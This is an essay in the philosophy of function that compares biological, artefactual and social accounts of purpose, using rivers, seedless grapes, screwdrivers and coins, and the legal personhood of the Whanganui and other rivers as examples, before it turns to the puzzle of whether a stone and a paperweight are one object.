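Wright's definition has a different problem, which is that it gives river channels the function of carrying water, though few people would say that a channel is *supposed* to do this. Moving water scours a channel and stops it silting up. The channel is therefore there because it carries water, and it carries water because it is there, so it meets both of Wright's conditions. Yet if the flow drops for good, the channel gradually becomes smaller, and it is hard to see what has gone wrong.

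The Wharfe's channel does not meet Millikan's requirement of copying. It has a long history, but it is not a copy of earlier channels that carried water well.

The organisational account doesn't require copying, so it has to exclude the river in some other way. Mossio and Bich (2014) argue in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* that the right sort of organisation is very unlikely outside the living world. They discuss the water cycle, in which clouds produce rain, rain feeds springs and rivers, rivers feed lakes, and lakes replenish the clouds. Georg Toepfer had argued that such cycles are purposive because every stage helps to maintain the others. Mossio and Bich answer that the water cycle is only a chain of transformations, in which cloud becomes rain and rain becomes river. An enzyme in a cell, by contrast, speeds up a reaction without turning into the product, and the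 reactions that enzymes control make more enzymes. Things that shape a process while staying intact are called *constraints*. On this account, functions require constraints that depend on one another for their existence, an arrangement that Mossio and Bich call *closure*.

This answer works well for the water but is less convincing for the channel. The bed and banks steer the water without turning into water, and the moving water keeps them in shape, so the channel looks like a constraint that helps to maintain itself. Defenders could reply that the channel, like the candle flame, has no parts with separate jobs, or that it owes most of its shape to rock and slope, which the river didn't make. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on matters of degree, and a river with pools, gravel bars and a flood plain has at least some differentiation.

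Justin Garson has objected more generally that many simple, non-living systems would qualify. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, replies that the theory is a way of building models and that we should judge it by how well it guides experiments, not by counterexamples to a definition. That may be a fair defence of it as biology, but it doesn't answer the question about the river. Bich (2024) offers a more useful revision in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, where he finds closure too narrow a basis and looks instead to the ability of living things to control their own workings so as to maintain themselves. A plant short of water closes the pores in its leaves, but a river has no comparable way to maintain itself.

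### What ecologists mean by a river's functions

When ecologists speak of a river's *ecosystem functions*, they usually mean processes such as the decay of fallen leaves, the uptake of nitrogen and the movement of sediment. An ecologist who measures how fast leaves rot in the Wharfe needn't suppose that the river is *for* rotting leaves. "Function" here means little more than "effect", or else a contribution of the kind that Cummins had in mind, so this usage doesn't settle the matter against these philosophers. Ecologists often call the benefits that people get from such processes, such as clean water, *ecosystem services*. These are examples of Kant's relative purposiveness, because they are good for somebody, and we can't infer from that what the river is for.

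Saying that a river is functioning *badly* implies a standard for how it should function. Sewage may kill the fish while bacteria break down waste faster than ever, so the standard can't be the amount of activity. It might be the river's condition before people interfered with it, but a difference from that condition shows only that the river has changed. To say that the river has failed, one needs a reason why it should match its past condition.

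An ecosystem might conceivably supply a standard of its own, because Mossio and Bich allow that ecosystems could have closure. Alder roots, for example, hold a riverbank together, and the bank supports the alders. If enough of a river's living community maintained itself in this way, holding the bank might be a natural function of the roots, and the flowing water might have a function too. These functions would exist within the community, and whether the river is for swimming would still depend on people.

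### Colds, and the standard of good and bad

Searle has three objections to Wright and Millikan. The first is to Millikan's reliance on history. If every theory of how hearts are copied turned out to be false, he says, his heart would still function to pump blood. This is a fair point about the ordinary word "function", which people used long before anyone knew about evolution, but Millikan's theoretical definition needn't match ordinary usage.

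Mossio and colleagues raise a related objection that is harder to answer. If history alone determines functions, they argue, then stating the function of someone's heart says nothing about what it does for him now. Defenders of the historical view reply that we can't distinguish a proper function from a lucky benefit by present usefulness. Several philosophers, including Millikan, have concluded that we need two concepts of function, one for why a part is there and one for what it contributes. That seems sensible, since cardiologists and evolutionary biologists often ask different questions.

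Searle's second objection is that Wright's definition, and apparently Millikan's too, makes spreading germs the function of colds, whereas we ordinarily think that colds have no function. His reasoning is that colds spread cold germs, and there would be no colds if they didn't.

The example sounds less absurd when we ask whose function it would be. If viruses that make people sneeze get copied more often, causing sneezes may well be a proper function of some part of the virus. That is no stranger than saying that burrs are for clinging to fur, though the sheep gains nothing by it. It would be absurd to say that the cold has a function in the patient, but the organisational account avoids this because the cold doesn't help to maintain him. The objection is stronger against Wright, because his definition mentions only a thing and its effects and doesn't say what the function belongs to.

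The third objection is that these definitions leave the standard of good and bad unexplained. Searle grants that Millikan can describe a heart that has a function and doesn't carry it out, but he denies that she can explain why this makes it a *worse* heart. Her appeal to history distinguishes pumping from thumping without relying on anyone's values, but that doesn't by itself set a standard. Similarly, a man doesn't fail at anything by becoming a dentist, even if he comes from five generations of butchers and butchery is the only reason his family is in the town.

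Mossio and colleagues try to find the standard in the organism itself. An organism must do certain things to keep existing, so they treat the conditions of its existence as the norms of its activity. This is an improvement, because the failure now makes a difference to the thing that fails. But a candle flame must also stay hot or go out, and nobody thinks that a flame does wrong by going out. Mossio and colleagues accept that flames have such norms and deny only that the parts of a flame have functions. The "must" here seems to mean only that one thing is necessary for another.

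Perhaps biology needs no more than that. A rat-catcher can tell a healthy rat from a sick one while wishing them all dead. He doesn't value the survival of rats, so it would be odd to say that he is projecting that value onto them. He judges their hearts by a standard that he can state and apply without endorsing it, as an atheist can judge whether a priest has said Mass correctly. Searle could reply that biologists set the standard for rats, just as people set the standard for the Mass, but nobody decided what keeps a rat alive.

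So there is a standard that doesn't depend on the observer's values, but it gives no one a reason to care whether the rat meets it. Moosavi's *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* uses the organisational account to defend a much stronger claim, that moral goodness is one instance of a natural goodness that plants and animals also have. That would need an argument that what keeps an organism going is also good in a stronger sense. The rat-catcher can easily accept that a heart keeps the rat going without accepting that this is good.

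### Seedless grapes

All four definitions are easiest to apply when people are not involved. Sperber (2007), in *Seedless Grapes*, points out that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artefactual functions at the same time, and asks how these functions fit together. A seedless grape is a good test of the definitions. The flesh of its wild ancestors got seeds carried away, but the seedless grape has none. Growers propagate the vine from cuttings because people like eating the fruit, so the flesh still helps the vine to spread.

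The theories disagree about whether the flesh of a seedless grape still has the function of getting seeds carried. The flesh of earlier grapes did this, which is partly why grapes have flesh. Read literally, Millikan's theory therefore implies that the flesh of every seedless grape still has this function and fails to perform it. Counting only recent history avoids this odd result. Mossio and colleagues would say that a trait which no longer does what selection favoured it for *had* that function and has lost it.

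The new function is harder to classify. On Searle's view, people assigned it when they grew grapes to eat. On Millikan's definition, giving people something pleasant to eat also looks like a proper function of the flesh, because it is why growers copied these vines and not others. Both descriptions can be true. The growers' preferences are states of mind, but they affect which vines get copied, much as the appetites of large mammals once affected which apple trees had offspring.

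An object can still have either kind of function without the other. A weed might come to look like wheat because farmers, year after year, pull up every weed they can tell from wheat. On Millikan's definition, the weed's appearance then has the function of deceiving farmers. The farmers did the selecting, but none of them assigned the appearance that function or would have wanted to. Conversely, a painter who buys grapes for a still life gives them a purpose that plays no part in the history of the vine.

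Growers' choice of the seedless grape both assigned its function and caused it to be copied, so we can't divide the fruit into a natural part and a part that people added. We can only ask what each function depends on. If everyone vanished, the assigned function would disappear too, because nobody would be left to use the grapes as food or regard them as food. The vines would keep fruiting for some years, and on Millikan's definition the grapes would still have the function of pleasing people, even though no people existed.

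## Where a tool's function comes from: design, use and history

Tools are made for a purpose, which makes their functions seem simpler to explain than those of seedless grapes, but several people may be involved with one tool. *Doing Things with Things* distinguishes the designer, who specifies what the tool will be like, the maker, who builds it, and the user. One person can play all three roles, but different people in those roles may want different things. The history of that kind of tool may also matter. For example, manufacturers keep copying screwdrivers partly because earlier ones drove screws.

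### Why a coin is not a screwdriver

Kroes reads Searle's requirement that people use, make or regard a thing as a screwdriver as a necessary condition, and asks what would be sufficient. Searle's only hint is that we don't doubt whether something is really a screwdriver, because its physical features enable it to work as one. But a coin's physical features also enable it to turn a slotted screw, so by that test a coin is a screwdriver, which Searle denies in a footnote.

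Kroes rejects the suggestion that the coin fails the test because it turns screws only in some situations, since the same is true of every screwdriver. A carpenter's screwdriver is too big for repairing a watch, so by that standard it would stop being a screwdriver whenever someone tried to use it on one. Searle could then no longer say that the object is plainly a screwdriver whatever the situation.

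Thinking of something as a screwdriver isn't enough to make it one either. Miller's hippies mistook an ice cream cone for a screwdriver, and it was still an ice cream cone. Requiring both conditions at once doesn't help. Someone who turns a screw with a coin thinks of the coin as a thing to turn the screw with, and it works, but the coin isn't a screwdriver. We could exclude the coin by requiring her to think of it as *a screwdriver*, but then we would need to know what a screwdriver is before we could say what she has to think.

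The obvious answer is that the coin's designers meant it to be money. Kroes asks why designers, rather than makers or users, should decide what a tool is for. He argues that their authority can't be a mere accident of custom, because then the connection between a tool's function and its physical makeup would be accidental too, which no engineer would accept. This doesn't seem to follow, because even if we defer to designers only by custom, they still have to shape the steel to suit the job. But Kroes is right that Searle gives us no reason to defer to them.

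### Broken screwdrivers

Kroes's other argument compares two statements:

1. This object has the function of driving screws.
2. This object has a physical structure such that, under certain conditions, it will drive screws.

If we ignore broken tools, the first statement implies the second. Searle's remark about physical features suggests that the second also implies the first. In that case the two are always both true or both false, so mentioning the function only describes the steel in another way, and nobody would need to assign it. Kroes calls the function a "definitional add on".

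This equivalence fails for broken tools, because the first statement is true of a screwdriver with a snapped tip and the second is false. Kroes also considers a good screwdriver that wears out, becoming a bad one and finally too damaged to be a screwdriver at all. He doubts that we can first establish by inspection whether it is a screwdriver and only then judge how good it is. The only available test is whether it can drive screws, which must mean driving them well enough, and what counts as well enough depends on people's purposes. He concludes that tools have a *dual nature*. They are physical objects, but they also have functions that depend on minds, and neither the physical object nor the function is enough on its own to make something a screwdriver.

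The argument shows that functions involve a standard, but not that the standard must come from somebody's mind. On Millikan's historical definition, a screwdriver with a snapped tip could be defective because it is a copy of screwdrivers that worked. History can't be all that matters for tools, though, because a melted-down screwdriver keeps its history but is no longer a screwdriver.

### Preston and Millikan on improvised use

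In 1998 the philosopher Beth Preston proposed that tools have two kinds of function. A tool has its *proper function* because of its history, much as Millikan had said. It also has a *system function* if it now contributes to a larger system, as Cummins had said. When someone puts up a shelf using a coin as a screwdriver, driving screws is only a system function of the coin.

This works well for a coin that is too thick for a screw's slot. The coin doesn't turn the screw, but it has no system function to fail at, so it isn't a defective screwdriver.

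In *Biofunctions*, which draws on her 1999 reply to Preston, Millikan accepts both kinds of function but objects that Preston and many others have overlooked or misunderstood how far proper functions extend. A chameleon, for example, has a mechanism for matching its skin to whatever is underneath it. While the chameleon sits on something brown, the mechanism has the more specific function of turning the skin brown, which Millikan calls an *adapted* function. Similarly, a honey bee may dance to send other bees in a direction that no bee in its line has ever signalled. The dance still has the function of sending them that way, and it *derives* this function from the mechanism that produced it. Millikan thinks human learning and reasoning also produce new things with derived functions, including people's purposes and the actions and tools they produce to carry them out.

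A new kind of tool can therefore have a proper function. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports that even Justin Garson, who defends a rival theory, concedes that derived functions might explain how new things acquire functions. But the tool's function then depends on what its inventor had in mind. Millikan thus reaches the same conclusion about inventions as Searle, although she also offers an explanation of how purposes arose in the first place.

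Millikan and Preston disagree more sharply about improvised uses. Suppose a dog learns to bring its owner the newspaper for a reward. Millikan denies, against Preston, that carrying newspapers is a new function of the dog's mouth. In her view, the mouth is for carrying things, and this dog has learned to carry newspapers. She says much the same of the nose that holds up spectacles, which is just another object its owner has learned to use. She also denies that a snail shell has the function of protecting the hermit crab that lives in it. Crabs don't produce snail shells, so the shell is only part of the crab's surroundings, like the air.

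Millikan doesn't discuss the coin here, but the same reasoning suggests that the act of turning the screw has a derived function and the coin doesn't, because nobody produced the coin to turn screws. Oddly, if the owner then files the edge to improve the fit, the coin acquires a derived function that it lacked when it turned the screw nearly as well, because she has now made something for the purpose. Preston can say more simply that the coin had the same system function before and after the filing.

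### Use plans

Houkes and Vermaas start from what people do with objects. A *use plan* is a series of actions, some involving the object, that someone considers taking to reach a goal. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, gives the example of driving a car. The driver can fasten her seat belt and check the fuel in either order, but she has to press the clutch before she changes gear. Using an object means carrying out a plan for it, so frying an egg on the bonnet in Death Valley also counts as using the car. Designing means working out a plan and communicating it to others. Designers often need a new object for their plan, but they can also use existing objects, including natural ones.

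A thing's function is roughly what it must be able to do for the plan to succeed. Houkes and Vermaas develop this idea in a book as the *ICE theory*. Under this theory, we are justified in ascribing a function only if we have good reasons to believe that the thing can do what the plan requires.

This makes Kroes's question about designers less pressing, because anyone can be a designer. Gardeners discovered that beer keeps slugs away from vegetables and told other gardeners, although no brewery had suggested it. In Houkes's view, this was designing. The brewers have their own plan for beer, so the same bottle can have one function relative to their plan and another relative to the gardeners'.

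Houkes explains *improper* use by the division of labour. Society and the law favour the plans of professional designers, but an improper use may still work well. When something goes wrong, fault can depend on what the user was told. Suppose a driver clogs her new car's catalytic converter by using leaded fuel. She is at fault if the manufacturer told her to use unleaded fuel, but not if she had no way of knowing.

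On this account, someone who recommends a coin for turning screws is designing, and the coin has that function relative to her plan. We don't call it a screwdriver partly because professional coin designers have a different plan for it. This reasonably explains how we talk, but it makes the difference between proper and accidental functions depend more on people's social standing than on the tools.

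### Four test cases

Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, tries to combine intentions with history. He counts an effect as a clear case of a tool's function if it meets two conditions:

1. People have reproduced things of this type partly because they had this effect.
2. Someone with control over the object designs it, makes it or intends to use it for this effect.

An object that meets only one condition has a marginal function. For example, a totem pole may strengthen a group's sense of identity although nobody intends this, and it has that function if the effect helps to explain why people keep making totem poles. The requirement of control excludes idle thoughts, so nobody can turn the Eiffel Tower into a birds' nest merely by deciding that it is one. A bather at Ilkley may likewise be unable to give the River Wharfe a function by herself, because she can do so little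 to it.

The theories can be compared on four objects: an early zipper that never closed, beer that gardeners put out for slugs, a stone that someone picks up and uses as a hammer, and a flint spear point whose makers and users are all dead. Some of the verdicts on these objects are inferences from what the philosophers say about similar cases.

| | Zipper that never closed | Beer for slugs | Stone as a hammer | Old spear point |
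|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | for closing clothes | for stopping slugs | for hammering, at least while in use | unclear |
| Preston | no function | a system function only | a system function only | for killing animals |
| Millikan | for closing clothes | the gardener's action has the function | the hammering has the function | for killing animals, perhaps only in the past |
| Houkes and Vermaas | a function only if there was good reason to expect success | for stopping slugs, on the gardeners' plan | for hammering, on the user's plan | for killing animals, on a plan nobody now follows |
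| Artiga | a marginal function | a marginal function | a marginal function | for killing animals |

The zipper is the hardest case for Preston, because it has no ancestors that worked and contributes nothing now. She uses the term *phantom functions* for functions that things have never been able to perform, such as an amulet's function of protecting against the evil eye. Artiga reports that Preston is inclined to say that such things have functions, but gives this up because she thinks no theory can accommodate everything we want to say. On her view, then, we can't say the zipper failed to do what it was supposed to do. She could reply that the inventor failed and the zipper was only a piece of metal, but most people would say that something was wrong with the zipper too.

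According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall Dipert calls something like the stone an *instrument*. It becomes a *tool* if someone intentionally modifies it, and an *artefact* only if people are also meant to recognise it as a tool. Risto Hilpinen calls the unmodified stone a *naturefact*. These names don't settle whether the stone has a function, but Artiga gives a good reason for treating it as a marginal case. The stone's use can explain where it is now, but not why it exists or has its shape, whereas an ordinary hammer's function helps to explain all three.

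Searle's view can support either the conclusion that the flint spear point still has its function, because people made it to be a spear point, or that it has lost it, because nobody uses it as one now. *On collectively assigning features to artifacts* defends the view that many artefacts keep their functions partly because a group continues to hold certain attitudes, which may be unconscious. This fits churches that have become bookshops, where the building's function changed long after it was built. It also suggests that the spear point lost its function when the last people who knew about it died.

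An archaeologist who digs up the flint will probably say that it *is* a spear point. She thinks she has discovered this, and she could be wrong. On a historical theory of function, she can use the present tense, because nothing that happened later can change why people made such points. Millikan thinks it would be confusing to say that a vestigial trait still has a function it can no longer serve, but she accepts functions that things very seldom perform, and she sees no benefit in drawing an exact line between the two cases. The archaeologist and her critics could agree on everything that happened to the flint and still disagree about whether it is a spear point or only was one.

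### Three answers about one glue

An object's design, use and history can also suggest different functions within the lifetimes of the people involved. Houkes describes how Spencer Silver tried to develop a strong glue but produced a very weak one. Another designer later found it ideal for notes that people could stick up and peel off.

When someone first used the original glue for a note, it was a failure by its designer's standard, because it was meant to hold things firmly. For the person with the note, it worked very well. Its history gave it no function, because nobody had yet reproduced the glue for anything it did. A chemist couldn't decide between these three judgements by analysing the glue, so its function can't be a property of the glue alone. The judgements agree for a pad of notes sold today, because manufacturers now make the glue weak on purpose and keep making it because people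 want weak glue.

Different people may have good reasons to prefer different accounts of a tool's function. As Artiga notes, many warranties cover only damage from proper use, so a manufacturer has to say what the product was designed for. An archaeologist may care more about why people kept making a tool, while someone who wants to turn a screw with a coin only needs to know whether the coin will fit.

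## Social and legal status: rivers as borders and as persons

A deep river can keep an army out even if the soldiers have never heard of a border. A general who relies on it for defense assigns it a function, which it performs because of its depth, much as a screwdriver works because of its steel. Marking a border, like serving as money, is a status function and depends on collective acceptance. Even a river shallow enough to wade across can mark a border, but only because people on both sides accept it as one. If a river that served both purposes dried up in a drought, it would no longer help the general, but the border would stay where it was.

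### The wall and the line of stones

Searle tells a story in which a physical function turns into a status function. A tribe builds a wall around its territory. The wall slowly decays until only a line of stones is left, but the tribe and its neighbours still treat the line as the boundary. Although anyone could step over the stones, they continue to affect where people go, as the wall did.

Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, gives the general form of such an assignment as "X counts as Y in context C". X is the line of stones, Y is a boundary, and C is the dealings between the tribe and its neighbours. The Y of one assignment can become the X of another. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering that sentence can count as a promise, and a promise of the right sort counts as a contract. Wading through a certain stretch of water may count as entering a country, and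 entering it without papers may count as an offence.

Rules of this form are *constitutive*. In *Departing from Searle in the Metaphysics of Institutions*, Gouvea contrasts them with *regulative* rules, which govern things people could do anyway. People could drive without a rule about which side of the road to use, but they couldn't play chess without the rules of chess. A ban on washing clothes in a river is regulative. The rule that makes the river a frontier is constitutive, because without it people could wade across the river but couldn't cross a frontier.

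People can collectively accept something without understanding or approving of it. Gouvea's example is a reading group, which can exist even if one member agreed to join only because she likes her classmates and has no idea what the book is about. People may also accept a border they resent, or one they never think about.

In his exchange with Searle, Barry Smith argues that acceptance isn't enough to establish a legal status such as ownership. Suppose a man murders the owner of a house, buries her under concrete and alters the records, so that everyone mistakenly believes he owns it. A defender of Searle can answer that people accept general rules and not just particular verdicts. Under the rules they accept, murder doesn't transfer a house, and the neighbours would agree that it wasn't his if they knew about the murder. Smith's example of a disputed border is harder to answer. If India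 accepts one line and China another, they may share no rule that selects either, and perhaps the two countries have competing claims there but no border.

People must also agree on what X is when a river is a boundary, because rivers move. At common law, the boundary of a riverside property usually follows the river when it shifts gradually but stays where it was when the river suddenly cuts a new channel. Two farms may then meet along a dry riverbed, which marks their boundary in the same way as the tribe's stones.

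A status brings what Searle calls *deontic powers*, such as rights, duties and permissions. The wall made it hard for a neighbour to enter, while the stones give him a reason to stay out. If he accepts the boundary, he has that reason even when the hunting is better on the far side and nobody is watching. Searle calls this a *desire-independent* reason. Designating the Wharfe as a bathing water likewise gives officials a duty to test the water, whether or not they want to.

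### Why Searle thinks status needs language

Searle grants that beavers impose a function on their dams, but he thinks only creatures with language can create a status. He argues that a tribe could have a language without money or property, but not the reverse.

Searle's main reason is that every status function starts with a representation that works like a *declaration*. A statement is supposed to match the world, an order is supposed to make the world match it, and a declaration does both at once. When the chair of a meeting says that it is adjourned, it is adjourned because she has represented it as adjourned. The stones look the same whether or not they are a boundary, and in *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle argues that institutional facts, such as their being a boundary, exist only insofar as people represent them as existing.

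Tieffenbach examines three of Searle's arguments for this conclusion and rejects two of them, that thoughts about institutions are too complex to have without language and that institutions would be invisible without symbols. Tieffenbach accepts the third with some refinements. It holds that a declaration is outwardly expressed, so a speaker can do something by uttering it, whereas a private thought changes nobody's status.

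Searle's own examples make it less obvious that words are needed. He says that a group that won't decide anything until Sally arrives may have made her the boss without announcing it. He still counts this as representing her as the boss, so "representing" must include much more than speech. Gouvea argues that Searle's earlier theory, based on collective recognition, covers more cases than his later one, based on declarations.

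According to Gouvea's summary, the philosopher Robert Wilson goes further and thinks that many animals can assign status functions. His evidence includes play in various species and territory marking by wolves, dogs and their relatives. The psychologists Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello take nearly the opposite view, arguing that even great apes lack the capacities for imitation that cooperation requires.

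Territory marking is much like the line of stones. A wolf could walk past a neighbouring pack's scent mark as easily as a man could step over a stone, so if the wolf turns back, the scent hasn't physically stopped it. Searle could reply that the wolf turns back because it expects a fight, so the mark would be a warning, like the smell of smoke, and would give the wolf no duty to stay out. That is a fair reply, but many people also stop at borders only because of the guards.

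People can, however, complain about a crossing that nobody noticed at the time, or agree today that a neighbour may cross next spring. Searle stresses that no other animal can create an obligation now to do something in a year's time. It is hard to see how a wolf could do this without something like language. Wilson's examples therefore support the view that a simple kind of status can exist without words, but they give much weaker support to the same view about the lasting rights and duties that make up legal personality.

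### What New Zealand did for the Whanganui

A *legal person* is anything that can have its own rights and duties in law, such as a company, which can own land or go to court. The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* gave this status to the Whanganui, the country's third-longest river. The Act settled claims by Whanganui Iwi, the Māori people of the river, who had petitioned Parliament since the nineteenth century and litigated over the riverbed from 1938 to 1962.

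Section 12 describes Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole" that comprises the river from the mountains to the sea, with all its physical and metaphysical elements. Section 14 makes Te Awa Tupua a legal person, with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one.

Because a river can't act for itself, the Act also set up an office called Te Pou Tupua to be its "human face". Two people hold the office jointly, one nominated by the iwi (tribes) with interests in the river and the other by a minister on behalf of the Crown, but both must act in the river's interests. The Whanganui Chronicle reported that the first two were Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira, and that they represented neither the Crown nor the iwi in their three-year role.

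The Act gave the river ownership of much of its bed by transferring the Crown's parts to Te Awa Tupua, and nobody may sell them while they remain part of the bed. It did not create ownership of the water. Existing private property rights and permits continued. People don't need Te Pou Tupua's consent to take, dam or divert the water, though they may need it to use the bed. The Act records that diverting the river's headwaters for a hydroelectric scheme remains a significant grievance for Whanganui Iwi.

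Officials whose decisions affect the river must take its status into account. Under some laws they must "recognise and provide for" it, and under others they need only have "particular regard" to it. They must explain in writing how they did so, but they keep their discretion. The river's status also varies with context, much as Searle's formula allows. For tax purposes, for example, the river and Te Pou Tupua count as the same person.

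The first practical tests were modest. The NZ Herald reported that Te Pou Tupua had to consider the removal of some power lines over the river and a change to the permit for a cycle bridge. The New Zealand Parliament's *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill*, which would transfer land to settle other claims, must also allow for the river's property. It has a clause for land whose legal description may include riverbed that already belongs to Te Awa Tupua.

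Te Ao Māori News' *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River's legal personhood* (2026) describes preliminary findings by Raffaele Sindoni, a Yale doctoral student who has interviewed about 40 people about the Act, including tribal leaders, farmers, councillors and environmental lawyers. He thinks the most significant effect so far is a slow cultural shift, in which local officials reconsider their obligations to the river, and Pākehā farmers (those of European descent) rethink their relationship with the land, sometimes reluctantly. These early interview findings don't show whether the water is cleaner.

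Reynecke is less hopeful, calling the Act's framework "instrumentally hollow". In Reynecke's view, Parliament avoided Māori claims to power, property and sovereignty by making the river a person. The river's authority over its own water is limited, which gives this criticism some force.

### The Ganges, the Yamuna and a goddess in Tamil Nadu

In India, judges took the initiative. In 2017 the High Court of the northern state of Uttarakhand held that the Ganges and the Yamuna were legal persons. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling on 7 July that year. The law lecturer Manjeri Subin Sunder Raj writes in Down To Earth's *Tamil Nadu's Tamirabharani or Porunai river is now a 'legal person'* that it did so because it saw administrative difficulties in making the citizens of one state responsible for rivers that flow through several. According to Sunder Raj, the Supreme Court then held in 2023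 that courts could not extend legal personality to such non-human things.

He prefers to give rivers rights without duties, because an entity with duties can be sued. He mistakenly says the Whanganui has only rights; section 14 also gives it duties and liabilities.

In the latest Indian ruling, *Sivanupandian v District Collector* (2026), the Madras High Court took a different approach. The case concerned a man resisting eviction from a 400-year-old pavilion on the banks of the Tamirabarani, a river in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. The judges upheld the eviction and then considered the river's condition. Mourners who perform rites for the dead there leave clothes and other belongings, and a clean-up in May 2026 removed at least 86 tonnes of clothing in about three weeks.

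Because the Supreme Court had stayed the Ganges ruling, the judges held that the Tamirabarani was a person "not because it is a river but because She is a deity". Indian courts have long treated Hindu deities as legal persons. The judges gave the river only the right not to be polluted, with no duties or liabilities. They banned dumping clothes but allowed mourners to immerse ashes in unfired clay pots, which dissolve.

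Part of the purpose was to persuade objectors, some of whom had appealed to religious freedom. The judges remarked that these objectors had no answer when asked whether they were entitled to desecrate their own goddess. The argument depends on what the objectors already believe and would have little effect on a factory owner who thought the river was only water.

### One river under several laws

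Several Indigenous nations in North America have adopted similar measures since late 2025. Calderón's *Colorado River Indian Tribes vote to recognize river as a legal person* (2025) reports that the tribes' council voted that November to recognise the Colorado as a person under tribal law. The resolution requires present and future councils to consider the river's needs. Upworthy's *How a youth group of Cherokee girls made history* describes a campaign by girls aged 10 to 17 for the "Longperson", a water system that runs from the Great Smoky Mountains to the Gulf of Mexico. In January 2026 the council of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians unanimously recognised five of its rights, including a right to flow unobstructed. In Canada, Anishinabek Nation's *Historic resolution advances First Nations sovereignty, ecological justice* (2026) announces a framework under which each member nation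 can recognise the rights of particular lakes and rivers, and a tribunal to hear alleged violations.

State legislatures and federal courts in the United States have been less receptive. The *State of Rights of Nature 2026 Report* by CELDF, a group that campaigns for rights-of-nature laws, lists Ohio, Florida, Idaho and Utah among the states that have banned them. Hawaii's legislators voted down a bill to make coral reefs and watersheds legal persons, according to Mondaq's *Coral Reefs Won't Enjoy "Personhood" Legal Rights In Hawaii*. The same article reports that in 2020 a federal court struck down Toledo's law on the rights of Lake Erie because it was too vague to warn farmers what they might be punished for.

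The Colorado River is a person under the law of the Colorado River Indian Tribes, but it also flows through Utah, whose law rules out rights for nature. Searle's formula allows for this, because the same X can count as Y in one context and not in another. Someone who thinks the river is a person regardless of what people accept will say that Utah is wrong.

### Creating a status or recognising one

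On Searle's account, section 14 of the New Zealand Act works like the statement on American banknotes that they are legal tender. The officials who issue the notes make them legal tender by declaring that they are, not by reporting something they have discovered. New Zealand's Attorney-General, Chris Finlayson, similarly spoke in 2017 of "granting legal personality to a river", as *New Zealand river recognised as 'legal person'* (2017) reports. The Act defines Te Awa Tupua as the legal person "created by section 14".

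People can have good reasons for creating a status. Searle regards human rights as status functions too, and thinks we can justify them by combining facts about human nature with a view about what is valuable. Someone could defend a river's rights in the same way and still hold that the Whanganui had no such rights in New Zealand law before 2017.

By contrast, Gerrard Albert, a spokesman for Whanganui Iwi, told the Whanganui Chronicle that his people had "always viewed the river as a single living being". The deed of settlement of 2014, *Ruruku Whakatupua Te Mana o Te Awa Tupua*, describes the river's values as innate and as a "natural law" that binds the people and the river to each other. If that is right, nobody enacted this law and no parliament could repeal it. In the Act, too, the Crown *acknowledges* that Te Awa Tupua is an indivisible and living whole (section 69) and accepts that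 this recognition rests on the customs and knowledge of Whanganui Iwi (section 71).

The wording of a statute can't settle which of these views is right, as an earlier New Zealand law shows. In 1903 Parliament deemed the beds of all navigable rivers to "have always been vested in the Crown". This wording presents Crown ownership as an old fact, but there were several findings between 1938 and 1954 that Whanganui Iwi had held the riverbed in 1840 under their own customs. The Madras judges wrote that they were recognising the Tamirabarani's personhood and also that they were conferring it. They cited an earlier decision that whether something is a deity depends on the faith of its worshippers. That closely matches Searle's view, though few worshippers would say that their goddess exists because they believe in her.

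Searle's distinction between statements and declarations removes part of the disagreement. Te Awa Tupua is a living whole under section 12 and a legal person under section 14, and the two provisions have the same grammatical form. Parliament can make the second true by enacting it. It can also make the river indivisible in some legal respects, for instance by forbidding the sale of the bed. But if the river wasn't alive in 2016, an Act couldn't have made it alive in 2017, so section 12 is best read as a statement, which may be true or false. A biologist couldn't simply refute it, because Whanganui Māori aren't claiming that the river is an organism like an eel.

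Although Searle talks of creating statuses, his theory also allows for recognising them. Whanganui Māori had accepted responsibilities towards the river under their own customs long before Parliament recognised them. By Searle's formula, the river could therefore already have had a status in that context, and the Act would then have recognised that status and created a new one in state law. Whanganui Māori could agree and still object that this leaves out the main point. On their account, they have responsibilities to the river because of what it is, and their acceptance is a response to that.

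Neither success nor failure in law could settle this remaining question. If officials consult Te Pou Tupua and the river gets cleaner, Searle can say that people accepted a status and acted on it, while Whanganui Māori can say that people have at last begun to treat the river properly. The Supreme Court's administrative worries about the Ganges have no bearing on whether it is a goddess. British imperial judges held in 1925 that a Hindu idol could sue and be sued, which an atheist could accept as law without believing in the gods.

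Events on the Whanganui may still answer the narrower question of whether the river's status can work among people who don't share the beliefs behind it. Searle remarks that status functions tend to work best when people are unaware of them. Someone who cares for the river because she believes it is a living being might care less if she came to regard that belief as a convention. The Pākehā farmers in Sindoni's study are therefore a useful test. If they come to accept duties to the river without believing that it is alive, acceptance will have been enough to make the law work, though Whanganui Māori could still be right that the river is alive.

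## One thing or two: the stone and the paperweight

The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017. Nobody thinks this created a second river, but it is less clear whether it created anything else. A smaller example makes the problem easier to examine. Suppose a woman takes a 400-gram stone from the bed of the River Wharfe on Monday, uses it all week to hold down the papers on her desk, and throws it back on Friday. Philosophers can agree about everything she did and still disagree about whether there was both a stone and a paperweight on her desk, or only a stone.

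### The argument from unshared properties

The argument for two objects has three premises:

1. The stone existed on Sunday.
2. The paperweight did not exist on Sunday.
3. If the stone and the paperweight are identical, they share all their properties, including whether they existed on Sunday.
4. So the stone and the paperweight are not identical.

"Identical" here means one and the same thing, not exactly alike, as two new coins might be. The third premise applies Leibniz's law, which few philosophers reject. In *Artefacts and Roles*, Vieu, Borgo and Masolo (2008) apply the argument to a pebble and add that the paperweight, unlike the pebble, depends on someone having chosen it. They work on *formal ontology*, which uses logical notation to describe what kinds of thing there are, often so that computer systems can share information.

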